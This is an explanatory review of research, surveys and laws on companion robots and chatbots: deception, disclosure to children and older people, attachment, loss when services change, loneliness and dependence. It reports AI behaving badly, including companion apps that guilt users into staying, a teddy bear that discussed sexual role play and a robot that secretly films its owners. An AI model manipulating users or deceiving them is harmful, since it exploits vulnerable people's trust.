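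A robot that looks away while its hidden camera keeps recording deceives its user, whether or not robots can have feelings. A person who looks away from someone undressing stops seeing them, and people reasonably expect the same of a robot with eyes. Danaher takes the example from a legal article by Margot Kaminski and colleagues and argues that the deception is a form of betrayal when the robot is a companion. He uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as buying a coffee, which carry only basic obligations, and "thick" relations, such as friendship, which also carry a duty of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend should therefore have to make it behave as loyally as a friend.

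Danaher says it is hard to explain what is especially bad about the betrayal in the hidden-camera case unless friendship with a robot can be real. A counterexample is a confidence trickster who pretends to be someone's friend to learn their secrets. The victim feels betrayed even though the friendship never existed. Turkle could condemn the hidden camera as strongly as Danaher does, on the grounds that the company used a false friendship to make people lower their guard.

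Protecting children is a good reason for Moxie to send alerts to their parents, but not to keep the alerts secret from the children. A child who did not know about them might have told Moxie about a bully in confidence, and felt betrayed when her mother brought it up at dinner.

### What care staff, families and older people think

AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes an experiment by Andres Rosero and colleagues that tested public reactions to Danaher's three types of deception. The 498 participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed people. They also disapproved of a shop robot that pretended to be in pain, but generally accepted a care robot that lied to a patient to spare her distress. The participants were therefore less accepting of simulated feeling than Danaher is. However, the experiment used only one story for each type of deception,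 so participants may have accepted the care robot's lie because it was kind, not because of the type of deception involved.

Giving Pepper a relative's voice would also be a lie meant kindly, but people liked the idea much less. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. They showed participants a video of the robot, and people in all three groups objected to giving it a loved one's voice. One older participant, who did not want to be deceived, said, "If it's the son, then it's the son." A family carer said that "Pepper should be Pepper" and that he did not want his father to think the robot was him.

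One professional carer disagreed. Her mother had dementia and was raging in the background when the mother's carers phoned, but the daughter could not leave work. She would have been glad then to send a Pepper robot that spoke in her own voice.

The daughter's wish is understandable, since a few minutes of a familiar voice might have calmed her mother. But a recorded message could have used the same voice honestly, because the daughter would have chosen the words. If Pepper made up its own replies in that voice, the mother would mistakenly think she was talking to her daughter, and might make a request or say something important that her daughter never heard.

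Surveys suggest that many people would not want to be deceived about an artificial companion. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (2023), Berridge, Zhou and colleagues asked 825 American adults, whose average age was 64, how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was human. About 69 percent were uncomfortable, including 44 percent who were very uncomfortable. Discomfort was more common among people aged 65 and over (73 percent) than among younger people (64 percent), and among women than men.

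*Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020) found much less concern. The researchers questioned 67 visitors to an exhibition, with an average age of 28, who had just handled Paro and three cheaper robot pets. When asked whether they had ethical concerns about older people using the robots, 60 percent said no and only four people mentioned deception. Participants also rated a list of possible problems from 1 to 7. Deception averaged 3.44, while unequal access for people who could not afford a robot averaged 4.72, the highest score on the list.

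These results are compatible because the questions were different. The American survey asked respondents about being deceived themselves, by someone they trust, about whether a companion is human. The exhibition visitors were thinking about somebody else's robot cat. They may also have felt warmly towards the robots after playing with them.

The Irish nursing-home staff, who mostly favoured going along with a resident's mistake, seem closer to the exhibition visitors. Koh and colleagues describe a home where a resident would not let go of her robot, even though other residents thought it was real and wanted to hold it. The staff tried to get more robots.

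These studies don't settle whether the deception is wrong. Danaher says of similar studies that they report the attitudes people have, which may not be the ones they ought to have. People can also overlook a problem. The Swiss participants worried about surveillance by smartwatches and home sensors but did not raise it about Pepper, which has a camera. Bradwell and colleagues accept that their visitors' lack of concern might mean people need to be made more aware of the issues. The studies also largely leave out people with advanced dementia, who are the most likely to mistake a robot for a living companion.

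People's opinions matter more when the decision is about them. Nearly a third of the Americans were comfortable with the idea of being deceived, so neither a ban nor routine use would respect everyone's wishes. Families could ask a relative early in the illness, while she can still give a considered answer. But a woman who said at 70 that she would hate to be fooled may at 85 be happily talking to a robot she takes for a friend. Her family would then have to decide whether to follow her earlier wishes or let her enjoy the robot.

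## What changes when users are told it is a machine?

Machine-nature disclosure is the obvious remedy if a robot's show of affection can mislead people. It means telling users, in words or through the robot's design, that a companion is a machine and what it can and cannot feel or understand. The message can vary. "This is a robot" corrects someone who mistakes a robot cat for a live one. "It cannot feel anything" is for an owner who knows the cat is a robot but thinks it gets lonely. "Someone is choosing its words" or "a company can switch it off" informs users about who controls the machine, which they may not know even if they understand everything else about it.

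### Telling children what a robot lacks

*Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reviews three early attempts at disclosure, which had little effect. In one study, researchers explained a robot's technology to children and let them control it, but the children felt as much companionship as before. In another, children saw the robot being programmed and still credited it with feelings and free will. In the third, it made no difference whether an adult introduced the robot as a machine or as a friend.

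All three mainly told children that the robot was mechanical. But children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind, so this doesn't contradict their beliefs. Van Straten and her colleagues at the University of Amsterdam therefore told children that the robot lacked intelligence, self-consciousness, emotions, an identity of its own, and an understanding of other people.

Their experiment involved 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. Each spent about 12 minutes with Aldebaran's Nao robot, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. It said the same things to every child. An experimenter sitting beside it interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she used the interruptions to explain the robot's limits, for example that it could only say what was in its computer. For the other half, she made unrelated remarks of the same length, such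 as that fairy tales often feature dragons and wizards.

A second researcher then asked the children to rate the robot from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the effect size, which is negative where the explanations lowered the rating.

| What the children rated | Unrelated remarks | Told of the robot's limits | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having humanlike capacities | 3.53 | 1.60 | −3.0 |
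| Being humanlike in general | 3.53 | 2.22 | −2.1 |
| Being alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | −1.4 |
| Being similar to the child | 2.74 | 1.89 | −1.2 |
| Feeling like company | 3.78 | 3.46 | −0.4 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | −0.6 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | −0.2 |

Only the difference in closeness was not statistically significant. Children who had just heard that the robot had no feelings still felt nearly as close to it as the other children did.

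The huge effects at the top of the table are partly an artefact. The questions about humanlike capacities closely matched what the experimenter had said, so a child could score low by remembering the lesson. Children also placed the robot on a nine-point line between a human and a machine, which is harder to do from memory. The explanations moved the average from 5.0 to 6.0, towards the machine. This is a real effect, of about 0.6, but far from a complete change of mind.

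The fall in trust is also open to interpretation. Trust here meant believing that the robot was honest and meant well. An adult had just spent 12 minutes pointing out the robot's shortcomings, and some children may have been responding to her tone. The answers of children who heard these explanations also varied much more than those of the other group (a standard deviation of 0.94 against 0.53), so the explanations probably lowered some children's trust and hardly affected others.

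### When the robot says it

The Amsterdam researchers did not let Nao give the explanations, because a robot that tells a child it has no self-consciousness seems to know something about itself, which undermines the explanation. They also thought that children would find an adult more credible.

In *Transparent robots* (2023), a robot told some of 276 children aged 8 to 10 that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children trusted the robot less and felt less close to it. They also saw it as less humanlike, which statistically accounted for some of the fall in both trust and closeness. Seeing the robot as less like themselves helped to account only for the fall in closeness.

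The earlier experiment may have been too small to detect the change in closeness, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that disclosure works better when it comes from the robot. The earlier results fit anything from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of nearly 0.4, and with 72 children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.5 or more. The later experiment had almost twice as many children. Both results are consistent with a small drop in closeness, whoever makes the disclosure. Nobody has yet compared the two speakers directly.

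The University of Amsterdam (2021) reported a finding from van Straten's thesis that children may consider robots potential friends whatever they know about the technology, so they might get the benefits of such a friendship without anyone deceiving them. The later experiment makes this conclusion look slightly too strong, because it suggests that honesty weakens the relationship to some degree. It doesn't show that the effect is large or would last beyond one meeting.

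### Telling children who is in control

In the 2020 experiment, an assistant in the room was operating Nao, but the experimenter told the children only not to distract her from her work. Even the children who were told about the robot's limits did not learn this until afterwards, when the researchers explained that Nao did not function on its own.

Van Straten, Peter and Kühne tested the effect of providing that missing information in a separate experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10. Some could see that a person was operating the robot and others could not. Within each group, the robot described itself to half the children. Those who knew about the operator thought the robot was less autonomous and less humanlike, but they felt as close to it and trusted it as much as the other children did.

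An operator in the room is quite unlike a company, though, because she has no subscription to sell and no reason to keep the child talking. None of these experiments tested what happens when children or adults learn that a business wrote the robot's affectionate lines, keeps a record of what they say, and can end the service.

### Do older people prefer a companion that doesn't pretend?

*Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (Asian Scientist, October 2026) reported a study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The underlying paper, in *Innovation in Aging*, has a more cautious title, which begins "Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots".

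The researchers invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot they had built on a large language model. It speaks in short, colloquial phrases and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. After one session, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. They were keenest if they felt confident using it, found it authentic and felt that the conversation was close and two-way.

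Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* reports that, among people who felt equally close to Ami Chat in conversation, those who saw it as more humanlike were on average less inclined to use it. This finding is narrower than the headline because it holds closeness constant, and a humanlike manner may be what makes a conversation feel close. If so, making the chatbot less humanlike could lose as many users as it gained.

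An earlier study by the same laboratory suggests that closeness and human-likeness are hard to separate. In *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), 32 people talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. The coefficient was 1.30 for closeness and −0.65 for human-likeness. If these are standardised, as the symbol β usually implies, a value above 1 is a sign that the predictors overlap heavily. With 32 people, the estimates could also change a good deal in a new sample.

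Rüth and Eifler (2026) found the opposite in an experiment that varied human-likeness, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Potential users were slightly more willing to use social chatbots that looked more humanlike.

The Singapore study also did not compare people who were told the chatbot was a machine with people who were not. Everyone met the same cartoon chatbot. Yow Wei Quin, who led the work, thinks people may enjoy a chatbot that holds a good conversation but dislike one that poses as a person. That is plausible and fits the American survey in which most people disliked the idea of being left to think a companion was human. But the Singapore data show only that some older people can enjoy a chatbot's company without finding it very humanlike.

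### Why attachment survives the truth

Disclosure can weaken an attachment only if the attachment depends on a false belief, and most owners of home robots had few false beliefs about them. The forum study showed that many Aibo owners bonded with a dog they knew was a piece of technology. Yang and colleagues likewise write that the people who mourned Jibo online fully accepted that it was artificial.

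These owners mostly valued things that were true of the robot, such as that it greeted them every morning and had been in the family for years. A notice saying that it is a machine doesn't change these facts.

Some people may even prefer a companion because they know it isn't human. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argues that people confide in chatbots because they expect that a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn everyone at school against them. Confiding in someone tends to increase closeness.

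Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that people can know something is not human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". Telling them again that it is a machine would not address that belief, but telling them it has no feelings at least would. In the Amsterdam experiments, that was the kind of message that changed children's minds.

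### The dispute over repeated reminders

In February 2026, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* opposing repeated reminders that companion chatbots are not human. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that reminders won't prevent attachment, because people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a person. They say reminders might strengthen attachment by encouraging people to confide, and may hurt people who have nobody else by pointing out that their only companion is not a person.

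Their most serious concern is suicide. A vulnerable user who hears that a companion does not exist in this reality might want to leave this reality to join it. They cite a young person whose final message expressed such a wish. One message cannot show that a reminder caused the death or would have made it more likely, but it is a good reason to test the wording of reminders carefully before sending them to millions of people.

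The argument that users already know the companion is a machine is in tension with the argument that reminding them could lead them to confide in it more. If they already know, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. It could still have an effect by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, but it might just as well make them more careful about what they say. No evidence yet shows which effect is more common.

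The evidence of distress is also indirect. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo found that users of Replika, a companion app, were most upset when their companion began to behave erratically. Some described feeling suicidal. But a sudden change in a companion's personality is more like a shutdown than like a notice that appears every few hours in the same words. Users might get used to the notice, as they do to most notices, and it would then do little harm or good.

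An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to remind users that they are talking to a machine. The case for reminders is strongest for users who don't know this or forget it. Young children may not know what a chatbot is, and an adult who is unwell may come to believe during a long conversation that it is conscious. A reminder also interrupts the session, so someone who has been talking since dinner may notice that it's midnight, whatever they believe about the machine.

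The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about being a machine and that companies should not be allowed to market one ambiguously. In an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo objected to sending reminders without knowing which words and moments are safe. A reminder is unlikely to hurt anyone during a chat about recipes, but it could be cruel just after a user has written that nobody else cares about them.

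A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning users to see a notice only at the start, every few hours, or at a calm point in the conversation. Laestadius points out that ethics boards would hesitate to let academics experiment on people in crisis, and that the companies hold the relevant data. She wants the companies to share that data and commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

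### What the rules require

Lawmakers did not wait for that trial. The table covers the main rules on telling users what a companion is.

| Rule | What it covers | When users must hear | What they must hear | Notice before a service ends | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British EPSRC principle | Robots | No set time | That the robot is a machine | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | That they are dealing with an AI system | None | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
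| New York companion law | AI companions, for users of any age | At the start, then at least every three hours | That it is not human and cannot feel human emotion | None | In force since November 2025 |
| California companion law | Companion chatbots | If a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also every three hours | That it is artificial and not human; minors also hear that they should take a break | None | In force since January 2026 |
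| China's draft measures | Human-like AI interaction services | At first use, at a new login and on signs of over-reliance; a prompt to pause after two hours | That they are dealing with AI, not a person | Yes, in advance | Draft published December 2025 |

The oldest of these came from a group that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, helped to convene in 2010. The group drew up five principles for robotics. Under the fourth principle, which van Straten and colleagues quote, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group accepted that a robot toy could give comfort by seeming to have feelings, provided that its owner could "lift the curtain" and find out what it really was. Under the fifth principle, people should also be able to find out who is responsible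 for a robot, information that most later rules leave out.

The European Union's rule is legally binding, with a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm CMS. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with a machine unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. That exception probably covers most social robots, since few people would take Pepper for a human. It fits badly with care homes, where the people most likely to be mistaken are not reasonably well informed. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider users who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them, which partly corrects this problem.

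The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are supposed to make such questions easier to answer. The Commission approved their content in July 2026 but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations*, they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

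New York's disclosure law goes furthest, requiring a statement that the companion is not human and "is unable to feel human emotion". The experiments with children suggest that the statement about emotion is the more effective of the two. It may also be more painful to hear, and the law requires it for every user, including lonely ones.

The timing is harder to defend. The opening notice is required at most once a day, and the countdown to the next one runs only while the conversation continues. A user who had three separate two-hour conversations with a companion in a day might see one notice, while a user who left a conversation open for six hours during housework could see three. China's draft partly avoids this problem by also requiring a reminder when the provider detects signs of over-reliance, but the provider must then monitor users' emotional state closely enough to detect them.

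California mostly doesn't require that adults be told they are talking to a machine if they couldn't reasonably doubt it, which is close to what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would want. Its rules for minors are much like New York's rules for everyone, but add a suggestion to take a break.

Yang and colleagues complain that both American laws mainly address chatbots and overlook the stronger attachment that a body may create. New York's definition covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking about the user's feelings. ElliQ would probably qualify, but a robot dog that cannot talk would not.

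Only the Chinese draft addresses service shutdowns, the event that hurt Moxie's owners most. It would require providers to give advance notice, but does not say how much. It would also forbid companies from offering older people a companion that imitates a relative. That would rule out the Pepper one Swiss carer wanted, which would have spoken to her mother in the carer's voice. The final text may differ.

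All these rules focus on telling users that they are dealing with a machine, which is the fact they are most likely to know already. Moxie's buyers knew it was a robot, and would have gained more from a line on the box saying that it would stop talking if the company stopped paying for its servers. Campos-Castillo notes that companion platforms, unlike therapists, have no legal duty of confidentiality. A user who confides in a chatbot because it won't gossip might reconsider on learning that a company keeps the conversation.

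### Telling someone who will forget

A person with advanced dementia may not remember being told that the robot is a machine, so a notice every three hours could give her the same bad news several times a day, each time as if it were new. But leaving her with the false belief is not always kinder.

People's wishes vary here too. In the survey by Berridge and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents had memory problems or had seen a doctor about them. After allowing for other differences, they were no more or less comfortable than other respondents with being deceived about a companion if they developed dementia. Staff therefore can't assume that people with memory concerns mind such deception less.

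A robot whose appearance shows that it is a machine can help people who forget what they were told, because nobody has to keep repeating it. Paro's appearance does this to some extent, since few people expect to find a live seal in a day room. But many older people prefer realistic robot cats and dogs, whose appearance makes it least clear that they are machines.

The laws give care workers almost no help with what to say, because the duties fall on the companies that make or run the system. The most direct advice comes from a review of low-cost robot pets by Koh and colleagues, who favour introducing the pet as a robot from the start. General advice on dementia care is to respond to the feeling behind a question rather than argue about facts. A worker can follow both by saying "This is a robot cat, and it purrs if you stroke it" when handing over the pet, and giving an equally short and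 honest answer whenever the resident asks. If the resident is happy and doesn't ask, there is little reason to raise the subject again.

If a user's belief that the robot is alive causes trouble, a true sentence about the immediate problem may help more than explaining that it is a machine. The resident who kept fetching milk for her robot pet could be told that it doesn't need any. The woman who thought her robot cat had died could be told that somebody had switched it off, and then see it start moving again.

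## Which findings carry over to language-model companions?

Four papers published since 2025 report randomised trials of chatbots with a total of 5,323 people, more than twice as many as in the 34 reports of robot trials that Kim and Jeon combined. The evidence on adults' attachment and dependence is now better for chatbots than for robots, so researchers can check whether the earlier findings depended on having a robot. For children, the evidence on chatbots and AI toys is still much worse.

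### Attachment and novelty

Replika is an app that gives each user a chatbot companion with its own name, appearance and manner. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 101 users to rate their relationships. They felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. In a second survey, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. The average was 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Aibo similarly scored higher than most people would expect of a machine, but lower than a living dog.

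Both groups came from online communities of Replika users, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most users, like the owners on the Aibo forums. The surveys would also fail Khan and Blagrove's test, because nobody offered users a matching chatbot with which they had no history. Hours of chat can't replace that test because, as Khan and Blagrove point out, infants in the first long-term study of how attachments form did not reliably prefer the person who did most of their routine care.

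A trial can show whether a companion's manner causes attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to its internal activity while it wrote a reply. The model joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own at the warmest setting, and was cold and formal at the other extreme.

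People who talked to the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when the conversations ended. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version and lower with the warmest. Adults in the short Aibo experiment had preferred the needier robot, but that experiment did not test how much neediness was too much.

The novelty wore off, as it had with robots. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The families who kept their Luka reading robots on a shelf similarly used them less but stayed fond of them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades in good friendships too, but their participants also came to feel less understood.

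### Losing a companion while the service continues

A chatbot's character depends on the underlying model, the company's instructions to it, its stored memories and the filters that check its replies. The company can change any of these on its own servers. After a change, the old conversations are still in the app, but the chatbot may reply differently. The user may then feel that the companion has gone, even though the service is still running.

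In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role play for users everywhere without warning them. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season doesn't explain the rise. Sadness was the most common emotion, but not significantly more common than anger, and some of the anger presumably came from customers who had lost a feature they paid for.

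The posts came from 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. Like the videos of children losing Moxie, the posts show that some people were very upset, but not how many. In March, Replika's maker let anyone who had joined before February restore the earlier version, but Moxie's maker had no such easy remedy.

OpenAI did not sell GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as a companion, but some ChatGPT users treated it as one. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who complained that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

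Even then, users could not rely on reaching the model they had chosen. OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The switch was a safety measure, but a distressed user could lose the familiar character just when they had turned to it for comfort.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so the share was higher among people who could choose it. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to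 Entrepreneur.

Some people protested for reasons other than grief. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o campaign in August 2025 and found that about 27 percent expressed a bond with the model, while 13 percent described relying on it for work. Many users also objected to having no choice. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts, which runs to March 2026, includes arguments about whether the replacement was adequate and how OpenAI should manage such changes. Both researchers searched for the campaign's hashtag, so neither collection represents ordinary users, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

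Some users rebuilt GPT-4o for themselves, much as Aibo's owners had paid for repairs. They used OpenAI's API, which lets programmers send text directly to a model. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed the most recent version of GPT-4o from the API four days after the retirement. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, so users who wanted one particular companion could get only an earlier version of it.

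OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after it removed GPT-4o. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 for its warmth therefore had to choose another model.

### Why some losses are harder to accept

Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities to learn how people make sense of losing a chatbot. They used grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that produced it. After an update, they might say it was "trapped" behind a safety filter, or try to carry its "essence" to another service by copying over old conversations.

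The study found three patterns:

- Users who gave the companion a name and called it a partner or friend tended to describe more intense grief than those who called it "it".
- Those who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again".
- Those who ended the relationship themselves more often seemed to reach closure.

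The second pattern is better evidence for ambiguous loss than anything from Jibo's slow decline, because these users say they can't tell whether the companion has gone. The third pattern is only weak evidence for giving people a say in the ending, because someone who decides to delete a companion may already be ready to live without it, and would then have coped better with a shutdown too.

### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

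*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reported relief from loneliness in experiments lasting from one session to a week. Longer trials have had less encouraging results, similar to those for Paro. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with Replika for three weeks and others to play word games. The games served as a control much like the disabled seal, giving people a pleasant daily activity without a companion.

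*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial in which Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. A month later, word games were more habit-forming than Replika. With 183 participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Kirk and colleagues' trial compared warm and cold versions of a companion and was large enough to detect a small effect. Both versions offered conversation, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the companion's manner. Warmth made people like the model more and feel slightly better after each session, but after four weeks the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

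### Dependence

In the best-known trial of reliance on chatbots, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

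Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. This finding attracted the most attention, but the researchers did not set how long people talked to the chatbot, so people who were having a bad month may have used it more.

The randomised comparisons are hard to interpret. Voice users were less dependent than text users after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent. But voice also made people talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice against 4.4 with text. Because voice affected time spent, adjusting for it could have created or hidden a difference between the groups. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later analysis of a four-week ChatGPT trial of this kind, found that daily use shifted people's preferences about whom to turn to for emotional support.

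The clearest evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from an experiment that blocked people's access to AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group met more people in person, and their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's. This effect is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the two-week group would show the larger improvement in loneliness about 53 times in 100.

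Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Some said that without it, they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. So a machine can displace human contact by being useful, even if its users feel no affection for it. Research on social robots has mostly looked for harm from affection and may have overlooked this kind of displacement.

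Zhao and colleagues' participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. A person who could not bear to lose a companion would probably have refused, so the trial is weak evidence about the people most likely to be dependent.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed heavier users of a more relevant product, Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing a year later, through less contact with people. However, only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people whose friendships were already fading may have relied on the app more. A quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, much as many owners of home robots put them away in cupboards.

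Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimated that a warm manner would produce this pattern in one additional person for every 23 who received it, or one in every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. These figures describe changes in ratings, not harm to people's lives, so they do not establish dependence.

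Chatbot research provides some evidence that companies exploit one-sided bonds, as Scheutz warned they could with robots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. These tactics kept people talking longer.

### Toys that run on language models

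AI toys put a talking character in a soft toy's body. Moxie was an early example, and its closure is still the best-documented case of children losing such a toy. Companies now sell teddy bears containing language models and a device that makes any stuffed animal talk. According to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?*, the companies rushed these products to market knowing little about how children learn or engage.

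Most of the evidence concerns what the toys will say. In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, included conversational toys in its annual safety report. Raicu, in *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, credits the report with prompting the news stories about an AI teddy bear. Domb (2025) reports in *AI teddy bears should not give bondage advice* that the bear, Kumma, used OpenAI's ChatGPT and would discuss sexual role play for up to an hour. The Hastings Center describes another toy, Miiloo, that insisted Taiwan was part of China.

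These examples show what a toy can say if someone raises the subject, but not how often a child would hear it. A scripted robot could not have made the same mistakes. Better filters can reduce the risk, though nobody can check every reply in advance.

Children may also take what a toy says more seriously than adults would, as the line-matching experiment with robots suggested. To test whether a toy's influence grows over time, researchers could have it give harmless wrong answers, for example about the number of beans in a jar, when a child has had it for a day and again after a month.

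The Hastings Center also reports that FoloToy offers to give its toys a parent's voice. Swiss carers and older people mostly rejected that idea when researchers proposed it for Pepper. Like a person with dementia, a young child may not understand that their mother did not choose the words.

Older children lose chatbots too, and a safety rule can take away a teenager's favourite character just as a shutdown does. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary, but quote users who called it "absolute hell".

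### What differs from a robot

The table gives the main differences between chatbots and robots, and whether each should make a robot finding stronger or weaker.

| Difference | Expected effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| No body or touch | Weakens the comfort that Paro gave | None of the chatbot trials included a robot |
| Fluent talk on any subject | Strengthens attachment and delays boredom | Not isolated, since every version in the trials was fluent |
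| Memory of past conversations | Strengthens attachment | Kirk and colleagues found mostly no effect in four weeks |
| Always available | Strengthens dependence | Zhao and colleagues removed access, but mainly from people using AI for practical tasks |
| Far more users | Same effect on each person, but many more people harmed | Surveys of use only |
| Character can change overnight | Strengthens the findings on loss | Forum posts before and after Replika's change |

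Most surprisingly, participants did not find a model with memory more likeable or engaging. Kirk and colleagues gave half of them a model that could draw on earlier conversations. These people clearly noticed, and they thought of the model as slightly more like a friend. The warm versions also seemed to remember more than the cold ones, even when they had no memory. A month may be too short to test the effect of memory properly, since the owner who refused to erase her RoBoHoN valued a history that had built up over years.

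A chatbot's lack of a body matters most in dementia care. A resident who can no longer follow a conversation can still hold a robotic seal, whether or not it is switched on.

In Kirk and colleagues' survey, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most of them used general assistants, not companion apps. With this many users, even rare harms matter. A serious harm to one user in 1,000 would have affected about 150 of Aibo's 150,000 buyers, but it would affect 20,000 of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users.

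A large user base can also help people who lose a companion, because they all lose it on the same day and can protest together. GPT-4o's users got six more months of access by protesting. Moxie had far fewer owners, and its maker had no money left to keep the service running.

### What a model may say about its feelings

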